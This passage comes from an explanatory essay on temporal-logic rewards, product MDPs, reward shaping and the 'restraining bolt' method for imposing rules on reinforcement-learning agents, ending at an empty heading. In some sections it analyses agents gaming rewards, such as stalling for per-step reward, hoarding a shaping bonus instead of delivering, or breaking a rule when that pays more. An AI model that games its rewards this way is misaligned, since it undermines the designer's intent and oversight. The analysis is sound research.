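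Most rules that designers write need much less memory. Brafman and colleagues describe the DFA's size as manageable in most cases, and *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes it as often quite small. The smallest DFA needs one state for each group of histories that allow the same continuations, and many rules have only a few such groups. "Never enter the kitchen" needs two states, one for robots that have stayed out and one for robots that have not. "Anna gets no second drink" needs three. Visiting n places in a fixed order takes n + 1 states, but visiting them in any order takes 2ⁿ, because the DFA has to track which places the robot has already visited. For example, Umili and colleagues use a task of visiting three objects in any order, and its DFA has eight states.

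Brafman and colleagues point out that the software can also avoid building the whole DFA by updating the list of possible NFA states during the episode and storing only the current list. An episode of 200 steps visits at most 201 DFA states, however many the DFA has. Converting an NFA to a DFA is easier for finite traces than for infinite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi note that finite traces require only the subset construction, whereas good algorithms for making automata deterministic are hard to find for infinite traces.

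With several rules, it is best to keep a separate DFA for each. Brafman and colleagues prove that if every DFA is minimal and the rewards for different rules have to stay distinct, no two combinations of the DFAs' states are interchangeable. Adding a rule then only means adding its DFA. Some combinations never occur. The DFA for "Anna gets a drink" has two states and the one for "Anna gets no second drink" has three, but only three of the six combinations are possible, because both DFAs track how many drinks the robot has served her.

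The translation does not reduce the memory a rule requires. For the party with twenty guests, the DFAs still have to distinguish about a trillion combinations, far more than an agent could explore.

### The product MDP

The product MDP adds the current DFA states to the state of the environment. Let the environment have states S, actions A and transition function Tr, and let the designer attach rewards r₁, …, rₘ to formulas φ₁, …, φₘ. The DFA for φᵢ has states Qᵢ, transition function δᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ. In the version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the states of the product are

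S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S.

The transition probabilities are

Tr′(q₁, …, qₘ, s, a, q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′) = Tr(s, a, s′) if δᵢ(qᵢ, s′) = qᵢ′ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is

R′(q₁, …, qₘ, s, a, q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′) = Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which qᵢ′ is in Fᵢ.

The environment therefore moves as it did before. Each DFA then reads the facts true in the new state s′ and moves too, and the agent receives rᵢ for every DFA that is now in an accepting state. A designer can also add the agent's ordinary reward to this sum. The formulas assume that the fluents are part of s, so the case where the agent cannot see them needs a further argument.

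Papers differ by one step in when the DFA reads each state, which matters for implementation. In the 2018 construction by Brafman and colleagues, each DFA reads the old state s instead of the new state s′, so the reward comes one step later. In the corridor, where the episode ends when the robot reaches the guest, the DFA would never read the guest's cell, so the robot would never get its reward. In the newer version, the DFA skips the episode's starting state. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by having the automaton read the starting state before the agent's first action.

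### Why the product is equivalent to the original problem

Brafman and colleagues prove that the product is equivalent to the original process with its non-Markovian reward. They use a definition of equivalence from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, which involves two functions. The function τ turns a product state into an environment state, here by dropping the DFA states. The function σ turns an environment state into a product state, here by adding the initial state of each DFA. Equivalence requires three things:

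- τ(σ(s)) = s for every s. This is immediate, because τ removes exactly what σ adds.
- If action a can take the environment from s₁ to s₂, then from any product state that contains s₁ there is exactly one product state containing s₂ that a can lead to, and the probability is the same. This holds because each δᵢ gives exactly one next state for every input. With an NFA there could be several next states or none.
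- Matching trajectories that start in s₀ and σ(s₀) earn the same rewards. This holds because the DFA for φᵢ is in an accepting state after a trace exactly when the trace satisfies φᵢ.

It follows that policies can be carried over from one process to the other. Let ρ′ be a policy for the product. For a history π that ends in environment state s and leaves the DFAs in states q₁, …, qₘ, define

ρ(π) = ρ′(q₁, …, qₘ, s).

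Both policies choose the same actions and earn the same rewards with the same probabilities, so if ρ′ is optimal for the product, ρ is optimal for the original process. The product has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent can act optimally under the non-Markovian reward with no memory beyond the DFA states.

De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the agent can use standard algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa without modification. Nobody has to write out the product, and the agent doesn't need to know the formulas or the transition probabilities. The software runs the DFAs alongside the environment and sends their states and rewards to the agent, which learns as if it were in an ordinary MDP. The theorem guarantees that a good policy has the same value in both processes, but it doesn't bound the number of episodes an agent needs to find one.

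### The corridor in numbers

Let the reward for the corridor rule be r and the discount factor 0.9, and let the episode end when the robot enters the guest's cell. The product has 3 × 3 = 9 states, but only five of them can occur:

- middle, q₀ (the start)
- left, q₁
- middle, q₁
- right, q₂ (the end, with the drink)
- right, q₀ (the end, without the drink)

The robot is in the middle cell in two of these states, and it should go left in one and right in the other. A policy that takes the DFA state as input can make both choices. With this policy, the robot moves left, then right twice, and receives r at the third step, which is worth 0.9² × r = 0.81r at the start. No policy can do better, because no shorter path satisfies the rule.

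A deterministic policy based only on the robot's position takes the same action in the middle cell every time. If the robot goes right there, it reaches the guest without a drink and the episode ends with no reward. If it goes left, it fetches the drink but turns left again when it returns to the middle, so it never reaches the guest and again gets no reward.

A policy that sees only the position can do better by randomising. Suppose it goes left from the middle with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. In the left cell it should always go right, since waiting there only delays the reward. Let V₁ be the expected return in the middle cell once the robot has the drink. With probability 1 − p it goes right and earns r. Otherwise it makes a useless trip to the left cell and is back in the middle two steps later. Therefore

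V₁ = (1 − p)r + 0.81pV₁, which gives V₁ = (1 − p)r / (1 − 0.81p).

At the start, the robot has to go left first, which happens with probability p, and it is back in the middle with the drink after two steps. Its expected return is

V₀ = 0.81pV₁ = 0.81p(1 − p)r / (1 − 0.81p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2p + 0.81p² = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p = (1 − √0.19)/0.81 ≈ 0.696, which gives V₀ ≈ 0.39r.

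The best randomising policy earns slightly less than half of what the robot could earn with the DFA state. It fails in the roughly 30% of episodes in which its first move is to the right, and in many of the others it loses time by returning to the left cell after it has picked up the drink. An agent that remembered its past positions could also earn 0.81r, because it could work out whether it had been to the left cell. Some deep learning systems do this with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. But these networks have to learn what to remember, while the DFA state provides the needed information from the start.

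### When the agent gets paid

In this framework, the software evaluates each formula after every step, on the trace so far. The agent receives rᵢ at each step where the DFA for φᵢ is in an accepting state, so it may receive rᵢ many times in one episode.

In the corridor, the robot receives the reward only once, because the episode ends as soon as the DFA reaches q₂. If the episode continued, the DFA would stay in q₂ and the robot would receive r at every further step, for a total of 0.81r / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1r. For a prohibition like G¬kitchen, the DFA starts in an accepting state, so the robot receives r at every step from the first until it enters the kitchen. A longer episode then yields more reward, which can make stalling worthwhile.

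A designer who wants to pay only once can write the formula so that it is true at only one moment. Brafman and colleagues give the example

⟨(¬g)∗; g⟩end

which is true only when the partial trace ends at the first step where g is true. It expresses the reward that Thiébaux and colleagues wanted in their two-state example. The corresponding formula for the corridor is

⟨(¬drink)∗; drink; (¬guest)∗; guest⟩end.

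In LTLf, the fluent-like abbreviation *Last* serves the same purpose, since the newest step of a partial trace is also its last step. Camacho and colleagues use *Last* to reward a care robot only the first time its patient takes medicine after lunch.

To postpone the verdict to the end of the episode, a designer can use the fluent *Done* and reward

φ ∧ F Done.

F Done is false until the episode ends, so the agent receives no reward before then. At the final step, F Done becomes true, and the agent receives the reward if the whole trace satisfies φ. φ has to be outside the F because, in F(Done ∧ φ), the software would evaluate φ from the last step onwards, which is correct only if φ uses past operators. Brafman and colleagues write done ∧ φ, which by the usual semantics would require *done* at the first step, although their explanation makes the intended meaning clear. They also add a *stop*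 action that lets the agent end the episode.

Rewarding the agent only at the end of an episode can change which behaviour is best. Suppose one formula is true when the trace ends in room A and another is true when it ends in room B. A robot rewarded on partial traces can visit A and then B and collect both rewards, but if it is rewarded only at the end, it can collect only one of them, because the trace can't end in both rooms. End-of-episode reward also changes the effect of discounting. With G¬kitchen ∧ F Done, a robot that stays out of the kitchen gets r once, at the final step, so a short episode now gives a higher discounted return than a long one.

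### Rewarding progress

An agent that is rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula may never receive the reward. By exploring at random, a robot in a corridor of three cells will soon deliver a drink, but a robot that has to complete ten tasks in order probably won't finish them. The DFA shows how many transitions separate the current state from an accepting one, so the designer can also reward the agent for getting closer. Adding extra rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

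Careless shaping can change the best policy. Suppose r = 100 in the corridor and the designer adds a bonus of 50 for every step that ends with the DFA in q₁. A robot that goes straight from the drink to the guest earns 50 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.81 × 100 = 176, but one that keeps the drink and never delivers it earns 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and the extra reward for a move from s to s′ is

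γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs something. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards form a sum in which all the intermediate potentials cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), for t from 0 to T − 1.

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. In an interaction that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a finite episode it does not vanish, so a policy could benefit from ending in a state with a high potential. Camacho and colleagues therefore subtract the last potential when the episode ends. With this correction, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general theorem in 1999.

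The potentials that Camacho and colleagues suggest for their medicine example, 0, 50 and 100 for the three DFA states, also fit the corridor. With r = 100, the robot's moves earn the following:

| Event | Ordinary reward | Extra reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the drink | 0 | 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45 | 45 |
| Return to the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 | −4.5 |
| Reach the guest | 100 | 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 | 113.4 |
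| Episode ends | 0 | −100 | −72.9 |

The total is 81, the same as without shaping, but the robot now gets its first reward after one move instead of three. If the designer left out the correction, a robot that fetched the drink and waited until a time limit after step three would keep 36.45 without serving anyone. The agent's state must also contain whatever the potential depends on. A potential based on the DFA state meets this condition in the product MDP, but not for an agent that sees only its position.

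Camacho and colleagues tested shaping with planners, programs that look for good actions by simulating a known model of the environment. In one set of problems, a student must pass every course, taking prerequisites first. On the largest problem, with four courses in each of four years, none of five planner configurations earned the reward in any of 30 runs without shaping. With potentials that grew with the number of courses passed, all five earned it in all 30 runs. In a second test, on fighting a wildfire, shaping raised a basic planner's average reward from 423 to 527, and the more advanced planners ran out of memory without it. These results show that shaping helps search, but they are weaker evidence about agents that have to learn from experience.

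### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. Umili and colleagues define it as a Moore machine, which is a DFA with an output attached to each state instead of a division into accepting and non-accepting states. The DFA for a rule becomes a reward machine when it outputs r in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and agents learn on its product with the environment in the same way. The main difference is that an algorithm produces the states from a formula, while a designer can draw a reward machine's states by hand and choose a separate reward for each. The two approaches are equally expressive if the formulas are in LDLf, since the histories that lead to a given output always form a regular set. In both cases, a learning algorithm with access to the automaton can use one experience to learn about several automaton states. From a single move from the middle of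 the corridor to the guest, it can learn what the move is worth with the drink and without it.

### Deep agents trained on automata

The equivalence theorem applies to any learning algorithm for MDPs, but it does not show how well deep neural networks learn on the product. Umili and colleagues (2026) tested this in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to visit objects such as a pickaxe and a gem, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. It sees either its coordinates or an image of the grid. All agents used the same algorithm, A2C, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. They differed in what they knew:

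- One had only the rewards and a recurrent network as its memory.
- One had the correct automaton state at every step.
- One had the automaton but did not know which observations corresponded to its symbols. It had to learn, for example, what a pickaxe looks like from the rewards it received.

The agent with the correct automaton state always reached the maximum score of 100 when rewards were shaped by the distance to an accepting state. The agent that had to learn the symbols came close, especially when it saw coordinates. The recurrent agent did worse and often settled early on a poor policy. These results are averages over ten runs per setting.

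When reward came only from completing or failing the task, all three agents did worse. On tasks without forbidden objects, even the agent with the correct DFA state reached only about 70 to 80 and then began to decline. On tasks with forbidden objects, that agent and the one that learned the symbols both ended with a score of about 0, having learned to avoid the forbidden objects but not to complete the task. The DFA state removes the memory problem, but the agent still has to find the reward, and here it rarely did.

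Shaped rewards also help an agent that has to learn the symbols. Without them, in a task with eight automaton states and only one accepting state, the agent learns nothing from an unsuccessful episode about which object was which. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the automaton as well as the symbols from raw observations and rewards, so the designer supplies no rule. This is useful for discovering the structure of a task, but not for imposing a rule that the rewards do not already contain.

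Another approach puts the automaton into the training objective. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* trains transformers, the type of network behind language models, on recorded episodes, without any new interaction with the environment. The network learns to predict the next part of an episode. A differentiable version of the DFA estimates the probability that episodes generated by the network satisfy the formula, and training minimises

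L = αL_φ + (1 − α)L_D

where L_D is the ordinary prediction error, L_φ is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability, and α sets the weight of the rule. The test environment was a small grid with bombs and goals.

With the Decision Transformer, a weight of α = 0.8 raised the share of episodes that satisfied "never hit a bomb" from 0 to 100%, and did the same for "reach a goal and never hit a bomb". Weights up to 0.4 had no effect, and with 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal. With the Trajectory Transformer, the best weights raised the share from 35.3% to 49.9% for the first rule and only from 1.8% to 4.7% for the second. With one environment and three runs per setting, it is hard to tell why the two architectures responded so differently. The method shows that a formula can influence training without being turned into a reward, but the designer has to tune the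 weight.

All these agents learn one task at a time. Other researchers train a single policy that takes the task as an input, so that it can follow new tasks without further training. In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the input is a DFA, and the policy learns to maximise the probability of reaching acceptance. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compares six methods of this general kind. The tasks in that comparison are in ordinary LTL, with separate sets for finite and infinite horizons, but the difficulties are relevant to LTLf too.

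Methods that take the whole task into account can plan ahead, but they performed worse as the number of propositions grew. Methods that pursue one subgoal at a time handled many propositions better, but they ignored how each choice affected later subgoals. For example, a robot might fetch a drink from the nearest bar and end up on the wrong side of the building from the guest. These methods also relied on a hand-made function that reduces each observation to the parts relevant to the current subgoal. Jackermeier and colleagues' software also made such comparisons much faster, cutting the time for ten training runs of one method from 14 hours to 8.2 minutes.

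## The restraining bolt: design, theorem and experiments

The product MDP gives an agent the memory that a rule requires, but it works only if the agent's state already contains the facts the rule mentions. Besides lacking that memory, the party robot doesn't know who its guests are or how old they are. De Giacomo and colleagues designed the restraining bolt for this situation. In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a small cylinder that owners connect to a droid, according to the official databank entry *Restraining Bolt*. The software version rewards the agent for good traces and passes it the current DFA states, but it cannot stop an action.

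### Two views of one world

The framework has two parties. The first is a learning agent, modelled as an MDP ⟨S, A, Tr_ag, R_ag⟩ with its own features, actions and reward. The second is the bolt:

RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

L is the set of all combinations of truth values that the bolt's fluents can take. Each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over those fluents, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The agent's features include none of the fluents. The bolt has no model of the world's dynamics and no access to the agent's features or learning algorithm.

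The agent and the restraining bolt are linked only through the world. A feature is a function that takes a world state and returns a value, such as a position, a colour, or true or false. From the same world state w, one set of features produces the agent's state s and another produces the fluent configuration ℓ. In the party example, ℓ contains the identities, ages and past deliveries that are missing from s. In classical knowledge representation, an engineer would have to write down how the two descriptions relate, for example that the person at the left-hand table is Anna. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this work because each action changes the world, both descriptions change with it, and the agent learns from the results.

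Suppose the robot hands Anna a juice. One step of the loop then runs as follows:

1. The robot's action a moves the world from w to w′.
2. The agent's feature extractor computes s′ from w′: the robot is at a table with an empty gripper. The bolt's extractor computes ℓ′: Anna, who is a minor, has just received a drink without alcohol.
3. The bolt feeds ℓ′ to its DFAs, and each one moves from its state qᵢ to qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓ′).
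4. The bolt adds up rᵢ for every DFA that is now in an accepting state. It sends the agent this sum and the new DFA states.
5. The agent adds its own reward R_ag(s, a, s′), updates its estimates and chooses its next action from the DFA states and s′.

The agent never sees the fluents. In their 2020 summary, De Giacomo and colleagues point out that it needs only one extra variable, such as an integer that encodes all the DFA states, and that this works for any bolt. For the drink-and-snack rule with two guests, 17 values are enough. The robot might receive the number 5 after serving Anna. It isn't told that 5 means "Anna has had her drink", but it can learn that delivering another drink to the same table when the number is 5 leads to a poor return.

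The method also works with other languages for temporal rules, including logics about the past, as long as software can translate their formulas into DFAs.

### The main theorem

The agent's policy may use the whole history of its own states and the DFA states:

ρ̄: (Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S)* → A

A solution to the restraining-bolt problem is a policy of this form that maximises the expected discounted sum of the agent's own rewards and the bolt's. The main theorem in the 2019 paper is that ordinary reinforcement learning can find one. The agent learns on the MDP

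⟨Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S, A, Tr″, R″⟩

where R″ is the product MDP's reward for the formulas plus the agent's own reward, R_ag(s, a, s′).

The theorem states that an optimal policy for this MDP corresponds to an optimal policy for the original problem. This MDP has no fluents in its state, so the agent should be able to act optimally without observing them.

The proof assumes that the current agent state, fluent configuration and action determine a fixed probability distribution over the next pair of agent state and fluent configuration. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this a loose requirement because the designer can add fluents until it holds. For instance, if the robot's success in carrying a tray depends on its battery, the battery level can become a fluent, even though no formula mentions it. The proof then reduces the problem in three steps.

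The first step produces a decision process with non-Markovian rewards whose states are pairs (s, ℓ). To fit the agent's ordinary reward into the same form, it turns each possible move into a formula:

F(s ∧ a ∧ X(Last ∧ s′))

This formula is true of a partial trace exactly when the trace's latest move went from s to s′ by action a, so attaching R_ag(s, a, s′) to it reproduces the original reward. There are very many such formulas, but nobody has to build them. Policies in this process can still depend on ℓ only through its effect on the DFAs.

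In the second step, the equivalence theorem of Brafman and colleagues turns this process into an MDP with states (q₁, …, qₘ, s, ℓ). The formulas for single moves are removed again because the ordinary reward doesn't depend on history. The agent can now choose its action based on the current DFA states and s, without using earlier states.

The third step removes ℓ by averaging over it. For this to be harmless, the value of a state must be the same whatever the hidden fluents are. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that a DFA's next state depends only on its old state and the new fluents ℓ′, so the old fluents ℓ are unnecessary. From this they conclude that

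P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a),

where q stands for all the DFA states together. The remark about the DFA is true by definition. The equation is a much stronger claim, because it also concerns how the world moves, and it fails in some environments.

*Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, defined a solution as a policy on the history of the agent's own states alone. But its method used DFA states, which an agent generally cannot work out from its own states because the DFAs read fluents. The 2019 definition resolves this mismatch by making the DFA states observable.

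### What the designers still have to supply

Designers who use the bolt do not have to map between the two descriptions, but they still have to do most of the other work. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent learns in simulation before acting in the real world, so someone has to build a simulator that reproduces every development relevant to the task and the rule. In the party example, the simulator has to cover guests and drinks as well as the robot's movements.

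The bolt also needs sensors, virtual ones for the simulator and real ones for the world. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply the guests' identities and ages. The theorem assumes that the DFAs always advance correctly, but if the service mistakes a sixteen-year-old for an adult, the bolt will reward the robot for serving them wine, and the robot cannot detect the error.

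According to the 2019 paper, the bolt's designer only needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, so that the bolt's rewards can be scaled to match. The paper treats the choice of scale as important but outside its scope. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and the bolt adds 0.1 for a correct round of serving. The bolt will then have little influence whenever following the rule means making one fewer delivery.

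The bolt has to stay in place after training because the learned policy takes the DFA states as input at every step of a real party. The extra rewards can stop once learning is over, but the bolt's sensors have to keep running. Without them, the robot is like the corridor robot that cannot tell whether it has already fetched the drink.

### How the experiments worked

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt on two games, a simulated party, and a set of Minecraft-like tasks. All agents learned with n-step Sarsa. Sarsa estimates the return for each state-action pair and adjusts the estimate towards what the agent then observes. The n-step version adds up the next n rewards and uses an estimate only for later rewards. With n = 100, a single update can use a reward for completing part of a rule to adjust the estimate for a decision made a hundred steps earlier. The discount factor was 0.999,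 so a reward 100 steps away kept about 90% of its value. The exploration rate was 0.2, so the agent acted at random on about one step in five. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the overall trend did not depend on these settings.

An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, reached a DFA state from which it could no longer do so, or used up its allowed actions. The software also applied reward shaping based on the DFA. In the 2018 version, De Giacomo and colleagues describe a potential that rises as the DFA gets closer to an accepting state. They also describe a variant that recalculates the potentials while the software builds the DFA, but they report results only for potentials computed in advance.

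| Task | Agent's actions | Training time | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | move and fire | 5 minutes | clear the columns from left to right |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | move only | 1 hour | clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | up, down, left, right | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | drive and turn | 1 hour | 21 correct visits |
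| Cocktail party, two guests | move, grasp, deliver | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries |
| Minecraft-like world | up, down, left, right, get, use | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft-like world | drive, turn, get, use | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

The programs were unoptimised Python running on a single thread, so the times are a poor guide to how fast the method could be. They also don't measure how often the agent succeeds, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the rule, though not necessarily the best one.

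### One rule for two Breakout players

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's state contains the positions of the paddle and ball, and the ball's direction. The agent cannot see the bricks, but it earns a reward whenever the ball hits one. With this reward alone, it can learn to clear the wall in whatever order is easiest.

The bolt detects whether each brick is still there. Its rule requires the agent to remove all bricks in a column before it completes any column further right, though it may hit some bricks in those later columns first. De Giacomo and colleagues gave this rule to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire straight up. Both learned to follow the rule, with different policies.

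The firing agent can stand under the first column and fire until the DFA state changes, then move to the next column. The agent that can only bounce the ball has a harder job because it has to steer the ball towards the right column, and the ball also rebounds off bricks that the agent cannot see. The bouncing agent needed an hour of training for a wall of 20 bricks, while the firing agent needed five minutes for a wall of 24.

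The experiment is direct evidence that designers can reuse a bolt, because the rule and the bolt's features needed no changes for the second agent. But the learned behaviour did not carry over, and each agent had to train from scratch.

### Visiting colours in order

Sapientino is an educational game in which children aged five to eight program a small robot to visit matching cells on a grid. The version in the experiments has 5 × 7 cells, of which 21 are coloured, three in each of seven colours. The robot beeps to signal a visit. Its state contains only its pose, not the colour of its current cell. The bolt receives that colour and whether the robot has just beeped.

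One rule required the robot to visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and the other required all three cells of each colour. The agents reached the perfect scores, which are therefore 14 for the first rule and 21 for the second. The robot that could move in all four directions learned the shorter task, and the robot that had to turn before driving learned the longer one. De Giacomo and colleagues report similar results for the other two combinations but don't give the numbers. Since the two published runs differ in both the robot and the rule, we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the difference between three minutes and an hour.

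The published formula for the first colour also illustrates how easily a temporal specification goes wrong. Write vⱼ for "the robot beeps on cell j of this colour". The formula has three parts:

- ¬bip U (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃): the first beep is on a cell of this colour.
- G(vⱼ → XG¬vⱼ) for every j: the robot never beeps twice on the same cell.
- G(vⱼ → X(¬bip U another cell's v)) for at least one j: after a beep on cell j, the next beep is on another cell of the same colour.

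The third part is supposed to force a second visit, but it only has to hold for one of the three cells. If the robot visits cell 1 and never beeps again, the condition for cell 2 holds vacuously, and so the whole formula is true after one visit. Requiring the condition for all three cells would be worse, since every visit would then need another one after it and the robot would run out of unvisited cells. A formula that expresses the intended rule is

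¬bip U ⋁ⱼ(vⱼ ∧ X(¬bip U ⋁ₖ≠ⱼ vₖ)),

where ⋁ means that at least one of the listed options holds. It requires the first two beeps to be on two different cells of the colour. The score of 14 suggests that the automaton in the experiment enforced the intended rule and that the mistake is only in the printed formula.

### The party and the Minecraft-like tasks

The party experiment had two guests, two kinds of drinks and two kinds of snacks. De Giacomo and colleagues modelled it on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The bolt contained the host's full rule. After about one minute, the robot had learned a policy that made all four deliveries correctly.

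The fixed layout made this task easier. The robot had a map and knew where the drinks and snacks were, and each guest always sat at the same table, so it could learn what to bring to Anna's table without recognising her. The result shows that the bolt can supply the missing memory. It is much weaker evidence that the bolt can make up for missing perception, because the robot's own features already distinguished the guests by their location.

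For the Minecraft-like world, the researchers kept the two Sapientino robots and their state representation, and gave them actions for collecting resources and using tools. Each of the ten tasks was a sequence of such actions. Another bolt required the robot to avoid forbidden actions, such as trying to collect something where there was no resource. Both robots learned all ten tasks, but the turning robot took three times as long. Here the designer keeps the agent's features and changes the bolt, the reverse of Breakout.

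### What the results leave open

De Giacomo and colleagues report no baselines, repeated runs or violation rates. A comparison with an agent that gets the same rewards but doesn't see the DFA states would have shown how much those states contribute. In the corridor, they roughly double the best achievable return, but the difference could be larger or smaller in these tasks. A comparison with an agent that sees all the fluents would have shown how much their agent loses by not seeing them. This omission matters more, because the theorem predicts no loss. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear how often training succeeds within the time limit or how much the results depend on chance.

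For a device meant to restrain an agent, the most important measure is how often the agent breaks the rules. The scores come from runs without exploration, so they leave out what the agents did while learning. With an exploration rate of 0.2, an agent takes at least one random action in about 99% of twenty-step episodes. Many of these actions were probably harmless, but some must have broken rules, and the papers don't show how many.

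Training episodes ended once an agent could no longer satisfy a rule, so the agent lost all further rewards, including those from its own task. In Breakout, an agent that finished the third column too early could earn nothing from the remaining bricks. Ending the episode therefore acted as a penalty for violations. The experiments don't separate its effect from that of the bolt's rewards, which makes the results harder to interpret.

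Episodes also ended on success, when each of the two guests had a drink and a snack and the formula became true, so the robot never had to refrain from serving a fifth item. At a real party, the robot would still be in the room after that, with no experience of what to do next. It would also lack experience after a mistake such as accidentally giving Anna two drinks, which puts the DFA in a state from which the robot has never acted.

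Finally, the tasks involve little conflict between the agent's own reward and the rule. The Sapientino robot has no goal of its own beyond moving around, so the bolt gives it one. In Breakout, the agent can still hit every brick while following the left-to-right order. At the party, the four deliveries that the rule requires also earn the robot its ordinary reward. The experiments therefore show that a bolt can get an agent to do a task, but they provide less evidence that it can restrain an agent that has much to gain from breaking the rule.

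### The limits that the researchers state

De Giacomo and colleagues place their work among efforts to make learning systems safe, but they acknowledge that the bolt does not ensure that the agent satisfies the rule during training, as some methods for constrained learning do, or fully satisfies it afterwards. The designer can choose any features and write any formula, so the rule may demand something the agent cannot do. For example, a host could require a robot on wheels to serve guests upstairs. The agent would then conform as far as its rewards made it worthwhile.

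This position is more cautious than the researchers' 2018 position, when they wrote that an optimal policy was guaranteed to satisfy the formulas. They still wrote in the implementation section of the 2019 paper that, given enough training, the policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications in the real world. Only the weaker statement in the conclusion follows from the theorem. An optimal policy maximises a sum of rewards, and the largest sum may come from breaking a rule even when the agent could have followed it.

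An agent can learn with a restraining bolt without a model of how its actions affect the fluents. A designer who wants to be certain that the learned policy satisfies the formula does need such a model, which means writing down the link between the agent's description of the world and the bolt's. Model-checking software can then check the policy against the formula.

### The case for keeping the two views separate

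De Giacomo and colleagues see the separation as useful beyond restraint because it lets one team design the agent and another write the rule, and lets both reuse existing components. They contrast this with an earlier method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which the agent evaluates the formulas itself and so needs access to the facts in them.

The separation also allows simpler agents. In the 2018 version, the researchers imagine a physical robot playing Breakout. To track the bricks itself, the robot might need laser sensors instead of a cheap depth camera, and the bricks could still be out of range. With a bolt, the robot does not have to track them. The total equipment may stay the same, though, because the bolt still has to detect the bricks. A bolt saves equipment when the sensors are already in the room or when several robots can share it.

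A third advantage is that the agent has a smaller space to explore. A wall of 24 bricks has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible configurations, and an agent that tracked every brick would have to combine each reachable configuration with the positions of the paddle and the ball. For the left-to-right rule, the agent mainly needs to know how many columns it has completed in order, which the DFA state records in a handful of values. Leaving out the other details of the wall makes learning faster, but may also remove information that would help the agent play better.

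The idea remains in use. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi (2024) describe a growing line of work that represents the environment at two or more levels, with a detailed trace of features for the agent and a coarser trace of fluents for a monitor that rewards the agent.

### Learning a bolt from another agent

A bolt normally starts from a formula, but some people can perform a task without being able to describe it in logic. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes how to build the bolt from examples. An expert agent performs the task many times and labels each attempt good or bad. The bolt's sensors record each attempt as a trace of fluents. The L* algorithm then constructs a DFA that accepts all the good traces and none of the bad ones. The researchers attach a reward to the DFA's accepting states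 and place the new bolt on a second agent, the learner.

The expert and the learner can have different bodies, because the traces contain fluents rather than actions. In Breakout, the expert could fire at the bricks, while the learner could only bounce the ball. In Sapientino, the expert moved in four directions, while the learner had to turn. In the Minecraft-like environment, the expert could jump straight to any resource or tool, while the learner had to travel across the grid. The learner learned the expert's task in all three.

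*Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the WhiteMech research group's notes on these experiments, shows how simple the examples were. Each task had only one kind of good trace, such as red, then green, then blue. Bad traces included an empty one, one with only blue, and one that visited green twice. The software removed every step at which no fluent was true, so the learned DFA could capture the order of events but not the time between them.

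The experts were also less independent than the method suggests. The experimenters started with a known formula, used it to label the traces as good or bad, and later checked the learner's policy by running it alongside the original DFA. This is a sound way to test whether the method can recover a rule. According to WhiteMech, the learned DFA typically differed from the original but was close enough for these tasks. A human expert might label similar attempts inconsistently or omit a kind of mistake that the learner later makes. The learned DFA would then accept behaviour that the expert would have rejected, and the learner would be rewarded for it.

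## When the agent cannot perceive what the rule is about

The main theorem on restraining bolts states that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the DFA states, without observing the fluents. This holds only in some environments, because the proof discards the fluents at a point where they may still matter.

This objection seems to be unpublished, so it is worth checking against the proof step by step. De Giacomo and colleagues wrote in their 2020 summary that the agent can learn to conform to the bolt "under general circumstances", with no further condition. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) is about imperfect perception, but it restates the theorem without challenging it.

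### The proof, premise by premise

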